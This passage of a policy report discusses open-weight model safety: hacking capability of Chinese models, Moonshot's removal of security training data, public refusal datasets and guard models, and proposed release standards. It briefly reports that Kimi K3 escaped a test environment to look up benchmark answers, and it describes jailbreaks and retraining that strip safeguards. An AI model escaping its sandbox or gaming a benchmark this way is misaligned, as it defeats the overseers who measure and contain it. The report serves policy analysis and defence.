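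The delay may have helped defenders more than it improved the model. According to Axios, Z.ai disclosed on the day of the announcement that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But two weeks is a short time to fix so many flaws, and Z.ai could have run the scans without announcing a delay. By comparison, Anthropic's selected defenders had months with Mythos Preview before open-weight models came close to it.

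OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with similar skills would speed up attacks. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July gives some reason to doubt this. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. But that result became less reassuring a month later, when GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark.

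### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot chose to weaken the model itself, and announced the cuts in October together with Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to the company's account, as summarized in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's ability to exploit flaws kept rising as Moonshot scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version meant for release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

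Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released version on 81.0%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, on 33.3%.

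The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they undid only a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. An attacker could also make up much of the difference by making more attempts. If attempts on a task succeeded independently and all tasks were equally hard, a 90.5% success rate within three attempts would imply a 54% chance per attempt, and an 81% rate would imply 43%. At 43% per attempt, the attacker would succeed 89% of the time within four attempts and 94% within five. These figures overstate the attacker's chances because real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may be unable to do some of them in any number of attempts.

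Moonshot wanted only to keep an open release from extending what freely available models could do, and the cuts achieved this. Constantin reports that Moonshot measured DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash at 85.7% on the same test. The uncut model would have set a record for open-weight models, while the cut one scored below DeepSeek's. Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Outsiders cannot check either comparison, because the test is private. Tying the limit to other models also lets the permitted level rise whenever a competitor releases a stronger one.

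Moonshot published no general coding score for the uncut version, so the effect of the cut on ordinary programming is unknown. It cannot have ruined the model's coding, because the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Defenders also lost a little, because the skill Moonshot cut helps them confirm that a flaw is serious. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old code that seldom gets a security review, which may be one reason it did not cut more.

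Reputation probably played some part. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 had attracted scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. These events gave Moonshot reasons to look responsible, even to critics who weren't its customers.

Removing data doesn't change a model's willingness to help, but it is harder for an attacker to undo than trained refusal. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* shows that K3.1 Pro's refusals could fail almost completely under attack. An attacker who gets past them still has the model that solves 81% of the tasks. To recover the missing 9.5 points, the attacker would have to gather security data and retrain a model of nearly three trillion parameters. Few criminals can do that, but they could download DeepSeek's model instead.

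## Shared safety datasets and guard models

Several organizations give away hundreds of thousands of training examples for teaching models to refuse harmful requests, so developers don't have to write or buy their own. Others publish guard models, separate models that classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe and can serve as filters. Both could narrow the safety gap cheaply, but the public data covers the most dangerous subjects poorly, and developers are not required to use it.

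### The main public datasets

In June 2024, Ai2 released WildJailbreak, a dataset for safety tuning, and WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) explains how researchers made WildJailbreak's 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 plainly harmful requests and as many harmless ones that resemble them. The researchers then had language models disguise these requests the way real users do, which added about 83,000 disguised harmful requests and 79,000 disguised harmless ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, which refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones.

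*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) labels the 92,000 examples in WildGuardMix for whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. GPT-4 supplied many of the labels. When people checked 500 of them, they agreed with GPT-4 92% of the time on whether the request was harmful and 95% on whether the answer was a refusal, but only 82% on whether the answer was harmful.

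Peking University's datasets rely more on human judgement. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowd workers assessed the Alpaca model's answers to provocative questions, most of which came from a set that Anthropic had published. The dataset contains 99,734 different question-answer pairs, based on 16,851 questions. Its stated size of 333,963 pairs counts repeated judgements of the same pair. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later dataset that combines human and AI labels, grades the severity of the harm, and includes 166,800 comparisons between answers.

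NVIDIA made Aegis 2.0 specifically for companies to use. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (*Aegis2.0*, 2025) took prompts from public datasets and collected answers from an early Mistral model that often complied with harmful requests. Twelve annotators labelled the conversations, and a Google model wrote 5,200 refusals.

The table gives the licences that *HARC* (2026) and *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) list for these datasets. ODC-BY and CC BY require users to credit the source, while CC BY-NC also forbids commercial use. All five datasets are mainly or entirely in English.

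| Dataset | Size | Licence | Released models that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 prompts with answers | ODC-BY | Tülu 3, Olmo 3 |
| WildGuardMix | 92,000 labelled examples | ODC-BY | WildGuard, Tülu 3 |
| BeaverTails | 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs | CC BY-NC 4.0 | BeaverDam, a guard model |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 265,000 question-answer pairs | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Peking University's Beaver assistants |
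| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 labelled examples | CC BY 4.0 | NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard V2 |

Newer datasets are larger and cover more languages. *PolyGuard* (2025) introduced PolyGuardMix, with 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) expanded NVIDIA's data to 386,661 examples in nine languages, and *IndicGuard* (2026) extends that version to ten Indian languages. These three mainly serve to train guard models. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) instead links 106,009 real cases to 12,985 rules from laws and company policies.

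### Adding WildJailbreak to a training mix

*WildTeaming at Scale* tested how much safety tuning with WildJailbreak helps. The researchers started with Tulu2Mix, a general dataset for training assistants, and removed its refusals because some of them went on to comply anyway. This left about 300,000 examples. They then fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on mixtures of these examples and up to 200,000 from WildJailbreak.

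The first three result columns in the table give the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and the next two give the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused. Lower is better in all five columns, while higher is better for MT-Bench.

| Training data | HarmBench (direct) | DoAnythingNow (jailbreaks) | WildJailbreak (disguised) | XSTest: harmless refused | WildJailbreak: harmless refused | MT-Bench |
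|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu2Mix | 20.8 | 49.7 | 60.4 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 5.87 |
| Refusals removed | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 5.84 |
| Plus older public safety data | 66.0 | 27.3 | 67.7 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 6.10 |
| Plus all four WildJailbreak groups | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 6.29 |
| Plus direct prompts only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 6.21 |
| Plus disguised prompts only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 6.16 |
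| Plus harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 | 6.06 |

Training on the full set made the model much safer, with almost no increase in over-refusal and no clear loss of ability. Its MT-Bench score rose, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 75.9 to 74.6. Each group of prompts contributed to this result. A model trained only on direct prompts still complied with most disguised harmful requests, and one trained only on harmful prompts refused more than half of the disguised harmless ones.

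In a separate experiment with 150,000 general examples, adding 2,000 safety examples brought a large improvement. But the model needed up to 60,000 safety examples to average more than 95% success across refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. STAR-1 restored refusals with 1,000 examples, so how many a developer needs depends on their quality and on how many disguised requests the model has to withstand.

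The 1.7% result overstates how well the protection generalizes, because the researchers made that test the same way as the training data. On jailbreaks from another source, the rate was 14.0%. The models were also all small and had only supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much protection would survive later training stages.

The older public data barely helped, and the model trained on it answered more direct harmful requests than the one trained with no safety data. This data included Peking University's earlier Safe-RLHF dataset, which consists of comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers suspect the problem was using the preferred answers as examples to imitate, because the better of two bad answers can still be bad. *PKU-SafeRLHF* used comparisons to train separate scores for helpfulness and harm, and the resulting models did far better than before on both.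 A developer can therefore get little from a good dataset by using the wrong training method.

### Guard models as a second route

Meta released Llama Guard, an early guard model built from a language model, in December 2023. Its weights were public, but Meta never released the training data for the Llama Guard series, as Ghosh and colleagues note. Their own guard model, trained on the public Aegis 2.0 dataset from the same starting model as Llama Guard 3 8B, performed better than Meta's. Public data could therefore compete with Meta's private data, at least for classification.

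Early guard models had fixed categories of harm. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content and reason about whether the content breaks the policy. An operator can change the policy without retraining the models. OpenAI developed the models with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit launched in February 2025 that gives away safety software to organizations that can't afford to build their own. OpenAI cautioned that the reasoning takes time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better.

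Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a smaller model of this kind, with three billion parameters, which runs on a single graphics card. The operator asks it a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer promotes violence. If *z*(yes) and *z*(no) are the scores the model gives the two words, its safety score is

*s* = e^*z*(yes) / (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no)).

By default, the model flags the content when *s* exceeds 0.5. A service for children could choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms. Shieldstral covers text in 12 languages, as well as images, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

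A good guard model can protect a poorly tuned language model. When Rao and colleagues put WildGuard in front of a model, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. False alarms are the main drawback. The guard model in *PKU-SafeRLHF* caught 94% of unsafe exchanges but flagged 7.65% of safe ones. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 exchanges were unsafe, it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 757. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the test consisted of alarming questions, but even a small error rate produces many false alarms when almost all requests are harmless.

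A company that hosts a model can require every message to pass through a guard model, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Mistral offers no hosted version of Shieldstral, so *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* shows operators how to run it themselves.

A developer could build some of this protection into the weights by using a guard model during training, for example to give low scores to harmful answers. The downloaded model would then include the improved refusals, although users could still retrain it to remove them.

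### Arguments for and against sharing safety data

Sharing datasets saves developers from repeating the same work and lets outsiders learn which examples work. Researchers could test each WildJailbreak group only because they could publish and vary the data. Projects also build on one another. BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 all use prompts that Anthropic published, and IndicGuard builds on the expanded version of Aegis.

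Public data can make safety scores less meaningful, however, because developers may train on the same prompts that testers use. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, for example, the older public safety data included prompts from the same collection as the DoAnythingNow test. Training on that data lowered the attack success rate on the test from 66.0% to 27.3% but did not improve results on direct harmful requests. Developers can check their training data for copies of test items. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces a guard model trained on PolyGuardMix, reports that none of the 29,325 prompt-answer pairs in the related test appeared in the training data. But as with Tülu 3, training on similar prompts from the same project can still raise the score, so testers need private tests from a different source.

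Safety data on the most dangerous subjects is also the least suitable for publication. More than half of the labelled answers in BeaverTails are unsafe, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the dataset to train a harmful assistant. WildJailbreak largely avoids this risk because a dataset for teaching refusals doesn't need harmful answers. But a detailed list of the questions that biologists consider most dangerous could help an attacker even without answers. The category lists for BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis 2.0 have no separate entry for biological or chemical weapons, so public data is least useful in the fields where expert labels cost the most.

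Experts could share such data privately with developers they have vetted. Registration alone is weaker protection. For example, Ai2's *Model Card for llama2-7b-WildJailbreak* grants access automatically to anyone who fills in a form and accepts the rules.

A widely used dataset could also spread one group's values to many models. Ji and colleagues say that their annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the preferences in BeaverTails. Even these annotators agreed only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, compared with 82% on whether an answer was safe. Aegis 2.0 lists profanity as a risk, which a novelist's writing assistant would have to ignore. Developers can leave out categories they disagree with, and guard models that read a written policy make this easier. Differences in values are also a weak objection to shared datasets when they cover requests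 that almost everyone condemns.

Datasets also go out of date. WildJailbreak's disguised prompts imitate attacks from chat logs collected before mid-2024, and the dataset has no examples of an agent using tools. Repeating the automated process on new logs would be cheaper than hiring annotators again, but someone would have to keep doing it. New datasets that reuse older prompts have the same weaknesses as the old ones. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) found that refusals in many public datasets, including the safety portion of Tülu 3's data, follow the same few templates. Hu and colleagues found that refusals with written reasoning were much more effective.

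### The cost of safety tuning across languages

Most public safety data is in English, and simply adding refusals in other languages could make a model less useful to the people who speak them. In August 2026, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this cost for four open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They compared each model with a version whose trained refusals had been removed. Both versions answered harmless but alarming-sounding questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer. The safety cost for a language *L* was

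*C*(*L*) = the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the version without refusals,

and the extra cost relative to English was *C*(*L*) − *C*(English). Comparing two versions of the same model helps separate the effect of safety tuning from the model's general weakness in a language.

Safety tuning usually reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. In most cases, it also gave less protection against harmful requests in those languages. Chinese users of most models got about as much protection as English users but still lost more helpfulness. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lost little helpfulness in some languages only because its safeguards often failed to activate in them.

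Refusals accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the two versions refused at similar rates, but the safety-tuned models gave less complete and less practical answers, which a developer that counted only refusals would miss.

One limit of the comparison is that removing a model's refusals may affect its abilities more in some languages than in others, although Yoon and colleagues checked for this by comparing the versions on ordinary tasks. They tested no closed models, so the results don't show whether open-weight developers handle other languages worse than developers of closed models do.

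Translation is an inexpensive partial remedy. Joshi and colleagues machine-translated NVIDIA's English data and kept only examples whose safety label stayed the same after translation back into English. NVIDIA's earlier guard model, trained on the English data, averaged 64.2 on a set of multilingual tests. Training on the translations raised this to 81.7, and adapting culturally specific examples before translating them raised it only slightly further, to 82.8. These results are for guard models, however, and an assistant also needs translated harmless prompts with good answers. Without them, the additional refusals could worsen the drawback that Yoon and colleagues measured.

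### Why some developers leave free data unused

Licences are an obstacle for companies. The licences for BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF forbid commercial use. WildGuardMix's licence allows it, but Ghosh and colleagues say that GPT-4 generated 85% of the training examples, which limits commercial use because OpenAI restricts how others may use its models' output. NVIDIA therefore built its own system for labelling answers instead of using WildGuard. WildJailbreak also contains text from OpenAI's models, so a cautious company might avoid it too.

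The licensing explanation has become weaker since NVIDIA released Aegis 2.0, whose licence allows commercial use. The dataset contains 5,200 refusals, five times as many examples as STAR-1 needed to restore basic refusals. A developer would still have to add harmless prompts and check the quality of the data. Licences also don't explain why a developer that already trains on ChatGPT's answers, as Hugging Face did for Zephyr, would leave out safety examples from the same source.

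The public safety data available before mid-2024 was worse, and poor results may have discouraged some developers from using it. Adding a large dataset to a training run also takes time and computing power. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) argues that large safety datasets are expensive to train on and that developers can select a small part to train on instead.

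Mistral is the clearest example of a company that knows about free safety data and still releases weakly protected models. According to the technical report *Shieldstral* (2026), 45.2 million of its guard model's 54.1 million training samples came from public text datasets. Although that total counts many variations of the same texts, Mistral still had to write a separate procedure for each dataset and remove many incorrect labels. It used the data for an optional filter, in line with its view that deployers should choose the safeguards. Mistral may also use some of the data to train its assistants, but it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index.

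Systematic evidence on adoption is scarce because most open-weight developers don't publish their post-training data. The clearest cases are Ai2's assistants and guard models such as WildGuard, HaloGuard 2.0 and Shieldstral. Some developers may have trained assistants on public safety data without saying so. Other assistants show little sign of such training. In Ai2's tests, the two open reasoning models refused almost none of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, more than a year after Ai2 had published training examples of the same kind. More free data would help developers who want to do safety tuning but lack examples, especially in other languages, but it wouldn't give other developers a new reason to do it.

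## Minimum standards for releasing weights

A minimum standard could give reluctant developers a reason to do safety tuning by requiring them to publish certain results or put certain safeguards in place before releasing a model's weights. The European Union comes closest to imposing such a standard by law, but its strictest duties apply only to models that pose "systemic risk", mostly those trained with a great deal of computing power.

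### What the proposals would require

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay openly available, and nobody would have to withdraw existing ones. For the most advanced models, government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and publish testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer whose model exceeded a threshold could give the weights only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let researchers use the model in a closed environment without holding the weights. If neither option was safe, the developer would keep the weights private. The proposal leaves the thresholds to the institutes, so it is hard to tell how many of today's models it would affect.

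Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, start from the users. Anyone could download the weights of Tier 1 models, which are for learning and have deliberately limited abilities. Tier 2 is for research and business, with identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers frontier systems, whose weights would not be public. An independent body would give each model a tier from 1 to 3 on capability (*t*₁), autonomy (*t*₂), the consequences of failure in its field (*t*₃), and intended use and safety record (*t*₄). The model's final tier would be

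*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, *t*₄).

One high score is therefore enough to restrict a model. A system that works for long periods with delegated authority would move towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone put it in Tier 2. Many open-weight models can now work as agents, so their tier would depend heavily on how the body judged autonomy.

The safety score raises a more serious problem because, on a strict reading, almost every open-weight assistant would fail it, including small ones without dangerous knowledge. A model whose safeguards people can remove would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence. Casper and colleagues report that even the best protections against tampering have failed after several hundred steps of hostile retraining. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to models that would be dangerous without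 their safeguards.

Casper and colleagues propose a research agenda, not a list of requirements, but it helps show what a standard could reasonably demand now. Developers can already release a model in stages and test it after tampering with it, although they have no agreed procedure for such tests. Tracing altered copies is much harder, because ordinary modifications can erase the watermarks that identify a model, and mapping the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

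Developers report taking few of these measures. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025. They found that the documentation for six models mentioned choosing training data for safety, and that for one, gpt-oss, reported tampering tests. They found no mention of staged release, training to resist tampering, or ways to trace copies. Some developers may have done such work without writing about it.

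### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before deciding whether to release it. To find out how much harm a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing could do with the weights, the researchers trained versions of the larger model to almost never refuse and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

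The retrained model was generally weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests from SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or hacking either.

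This test found much that a refusal test alone would have missed. On a set of questions about planning biological attacks, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored higher than human experts. The test also showed that one precaution had little visible effect. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data in pretraining, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. OpenAI would still have gotten credit for the cut under a standard based only on whether developers filtered their data.

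OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that, on most biology tests, one of them already scored about as well. It did not retrain those models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision and that a standard based on existing models shifts as new ones are released. If each release may exceed the best open-weight model by three points on a 100-point test, ten releases could raise the level by 30 points without any developer breaking the rule. A fixed limit would prevent this. They also note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

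### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered on the European market, including by direct download, wherever the developer is based. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model released under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, is exempt from the documentation and information duties but not from the other two. A licence that imposes special terms on large companies probably doesn't qualify as free and open-source.

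The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that limit. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering.

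A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. A 7B model trained on 6 trillion tokens would need about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of the limit. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, that comes to about 3 × 10^24, so one of the most thorough release tests of an open-weight model covered a model that was probably below the EU's limit.

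The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that the Commission has sent requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers. The Commission has not published the full list, so it's unclear how many open-weight developers are on it. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, but this would not remove copies already downloaded. The testing of open-weight models therefore has to happen before release to be of much use.

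### American rules

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should be ready to act as capabilities grew. The federal government still has no mandatory standard. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary review of advanced models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* says the order expressly rejects any requirement for a licence or advance approval. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the government asks for access up to 30 days before release, with a secret threshold that depends on a model's hacking ability.

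The White House review does not cover open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework. The exemption was easier to defend in early August, when open-weight models were further behind closed models at hacking. Later that month, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which came much closer to the best closed models on exploit tests.

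California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and does not exempt open-weight models. Developers of these models must publish a report with each release and give the public a way to contact them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Z.ai, whose 2025 revenue was $105 million, would not have had these extra duties even if its models had exceeded the computing threshold. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar but does not take effect until January 2027. Congress may override such laws. A bipartisan draft published in June would temporarily suspend some state rules on AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

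Congress has paid more attention to where open-weight models come from. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that this use is widespread and hard to track because companies can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin. They also warned that someone could remove the safeguards of Z.ai's latest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

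Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would restrict models by origin rather than set a release standard, so a poorly protected American model would pass. Hedlin (2026) argues instead, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, that the United States should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. That would address the safety gap more directly, provided that safety was judged by measured behaviour.

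### China's rules and tests

China's binding rules cover AI services offered to the public, not the publication of weights itself. A recommended national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets security requirements for these services. In an interview summarized by ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan says China's frontier AI rules do not require regular adversarial testing and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

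The CAICT evaluations fill part of this gap, but they are not a condition of release. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them and issues certificates. In July 2025, it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, with two rated high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Publishing a grade for every named model before release would make these tests close to a minimum standard.

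### One standard applied to three models

Suppose a standard required developers to publish refusal and over-refusal results, test for dangerous capabilities with the refusals removed, and name a contact for safety problems. If a model exceeded a threshold, its developer would also have to release the weights in stages, starting with vetted researchers and defenders. The table shows roughly what this would mean for a university's 7B assistant, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

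| Requirement | 7B university model | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and over-refusal | Run public tests | Publish both before release | Publish both, including results under attack |
| Dangerous capabilities | Short screening test | Full tests in biology and hacking | Full tests in biology and chemistry, and an outside check on hacking |
| Safety contact | Shared address that staff monitor | Team that can warn users and hosts | Team that can warn users and hosts |
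| Staged release | No | Depends on the threshold | Probably not for hacking, unknown for biology |

The university could run the refusal tests in a day or two. SORRY-Bench, AILuminate and XSTest together contain about 2,100 prompts in the versions that researchers used to test Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. To test for dangerous capabilities, the university could start with harmless multiple-choice questions on related science and compare the new model's score with those of existing open-weight models. If the new model did no better, the university could skip further tests of these capabilities. The contact should be a shared address, because the student who trained the model may graduate while people are still using it.

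This standard would mainly reduce everyday harms. A team that saw a poor refusal score might add a few thousand free safety examples, which could stop the assistant from helping a stalker write threats or giving careless advice about self-harm. The standard would do little about biological weapons, because anyone seeking such help could download a stronger model. A base model with no safety tuning could meet the standard if its developer disclosed the lack of tuning and published the results.

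GLM-5.2 would need much more work. Z.ai would have had to publish both sets of refusal results before release, and it might have noticed the contrast CAISI later found between the model's refusals of openly malicious requests and of exploit development. Z.ai could then have trained the model to be more cautious, or explained that it meant the model to help security engineers. Z.ai had not published a safety framework, so outsiders had no stated policy to judge its choice against.

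Whether Z.ai would have had to stage the release of GLM-5.2 depends on the threshold. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model of its time, so a rule that compared it with other open-weight models might have required a delay. A fixed limit at GPT-5.5's score on ExploitBench would not have required one, because GLM-5.2 scored about half as high. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released about four months earlier. A two-month delay would have given defenders about six months with comparable closed models before the weights were public, as long as no other developer released the weights of an equally capable model first.

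Moonshot has already done some of what the standard would require, by removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and publishing the effect. In Moonshot's private test, a DeepSeek model was slightly better at hacking. If that result is correct, a comparative threshold would not require Moonshot to delay release because of the model's hacking ability, and a delay would also prevent little hacking. An outside tester would need to confirm the result.

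The refusal results would have to cover attacks as well as direct requests, because the model reliably refuses direct requests but its refusals can fail almost completely under attack. Testing might help most in biology and chemistry, which Moonshot's data removal did not address. If a test showed that the model could give novices serious help in these fields, Moonshot could filter more data or keep the weights private.

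### Costs and concentration of power

A standard that required every developer to repeat OpenAI's test would be unreasonable for a university. At the same assumed chip speed and $2 an hour, training the 7B model on 6 trillion tokens would take about 175,000 chip-hours and cost about $350,000. A full worst-case test would cost almost three times as much, even at $1 million, the low end of the attacker's budget assumed by Wallace and colleagues. A short screening test is affordable, and public safety data could help the team improve a poor result. Staff time is a more serious burden, especially for groups that publish many experimental models. These groups should be able to file one report for a whole family of models and add to it only when a new version behaves differently.

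Stricter rules could also leave fewer companies in control of the best AI. 高 reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models, arguing that open models increase competition and that without them a few closed companies would control the market. These companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes a related point about the White House's framework, which large companies saw before its publication while open-source developers were mostly left out. A public standard with published tests would avoid giving large companies that advantage.

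Toh and Jain accept that limiting access to frontier models concentrates capability, and say that access for vetted researchers reduces this problem without removing it. Staged release concentrates capability less than a permanent ban because the public eventually gets the weights. But a fixed threshold would cover more models every year as capabilities improved, including ones that no longer added much danger. Regulators would have to review the threshold regularly and explain why they kept or moved it.

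In the United States, a mandatory standard could also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. A duty to publish test results would be less restrictive than a licence, but American courts also limit what the government can compel companies to say.

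### Developers beyond a government's reach

Governments have little power over a developer with no business in their territory. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work only when applied at the right chokepoints. Licences are also weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military work, which the licence prohibited.

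Most leading Chinese developers want foreign customers, however, and Z.ai also has shareholders in Hong Kong. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's data removal suggest that such companies sometimes take precautions that no law requires. A small group that doesn't care about its reputation would be harder to influence, but it is less likely to have the money to train a frontier model.

Staged release is more vulnerable than published testing to a developer that doesn't take part. If one developer releases a model early, attackers can use it instead of waiting for the others, whose delays then achieve much less. Published test results still help buyers and hosts choose between models, even if a rival publishes none. This is a good reason to start with published testing and to demand delays only where the leading developers can coordinate.

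### Easy tests and defensive uses

A developer could satisfy the standard by choosing tests its model was sure to pass. Even a fairly chosen test can be too small. If a model complies with none of 100 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would do the same about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers may also add superficial safeguards to improve their scores. An outside tester should therefore choose some of the prompts and attacks and keep them private.

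A strict standard could also hurt defenders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models strengthen cybersecurity, and GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face during its breach. If Z.ai had delayed the weights for two months, Hugging Face might not have had them in time. Giving defenders early access through a staged release would reduce this problem, but small companies and volunteers might not get that access.

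The disclosure requirements need not have this effect, because they do not set a minimum refusal rate. Z.ai could have published the same results and still released a model that helped with exploits. This also limits what disclosure can achieve, since a developer indifferent to criticism could report terrible results and release the model anyway, unless customers, hosts or funders refused to accept it.

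### Platforms, funders and buyers as enforcers

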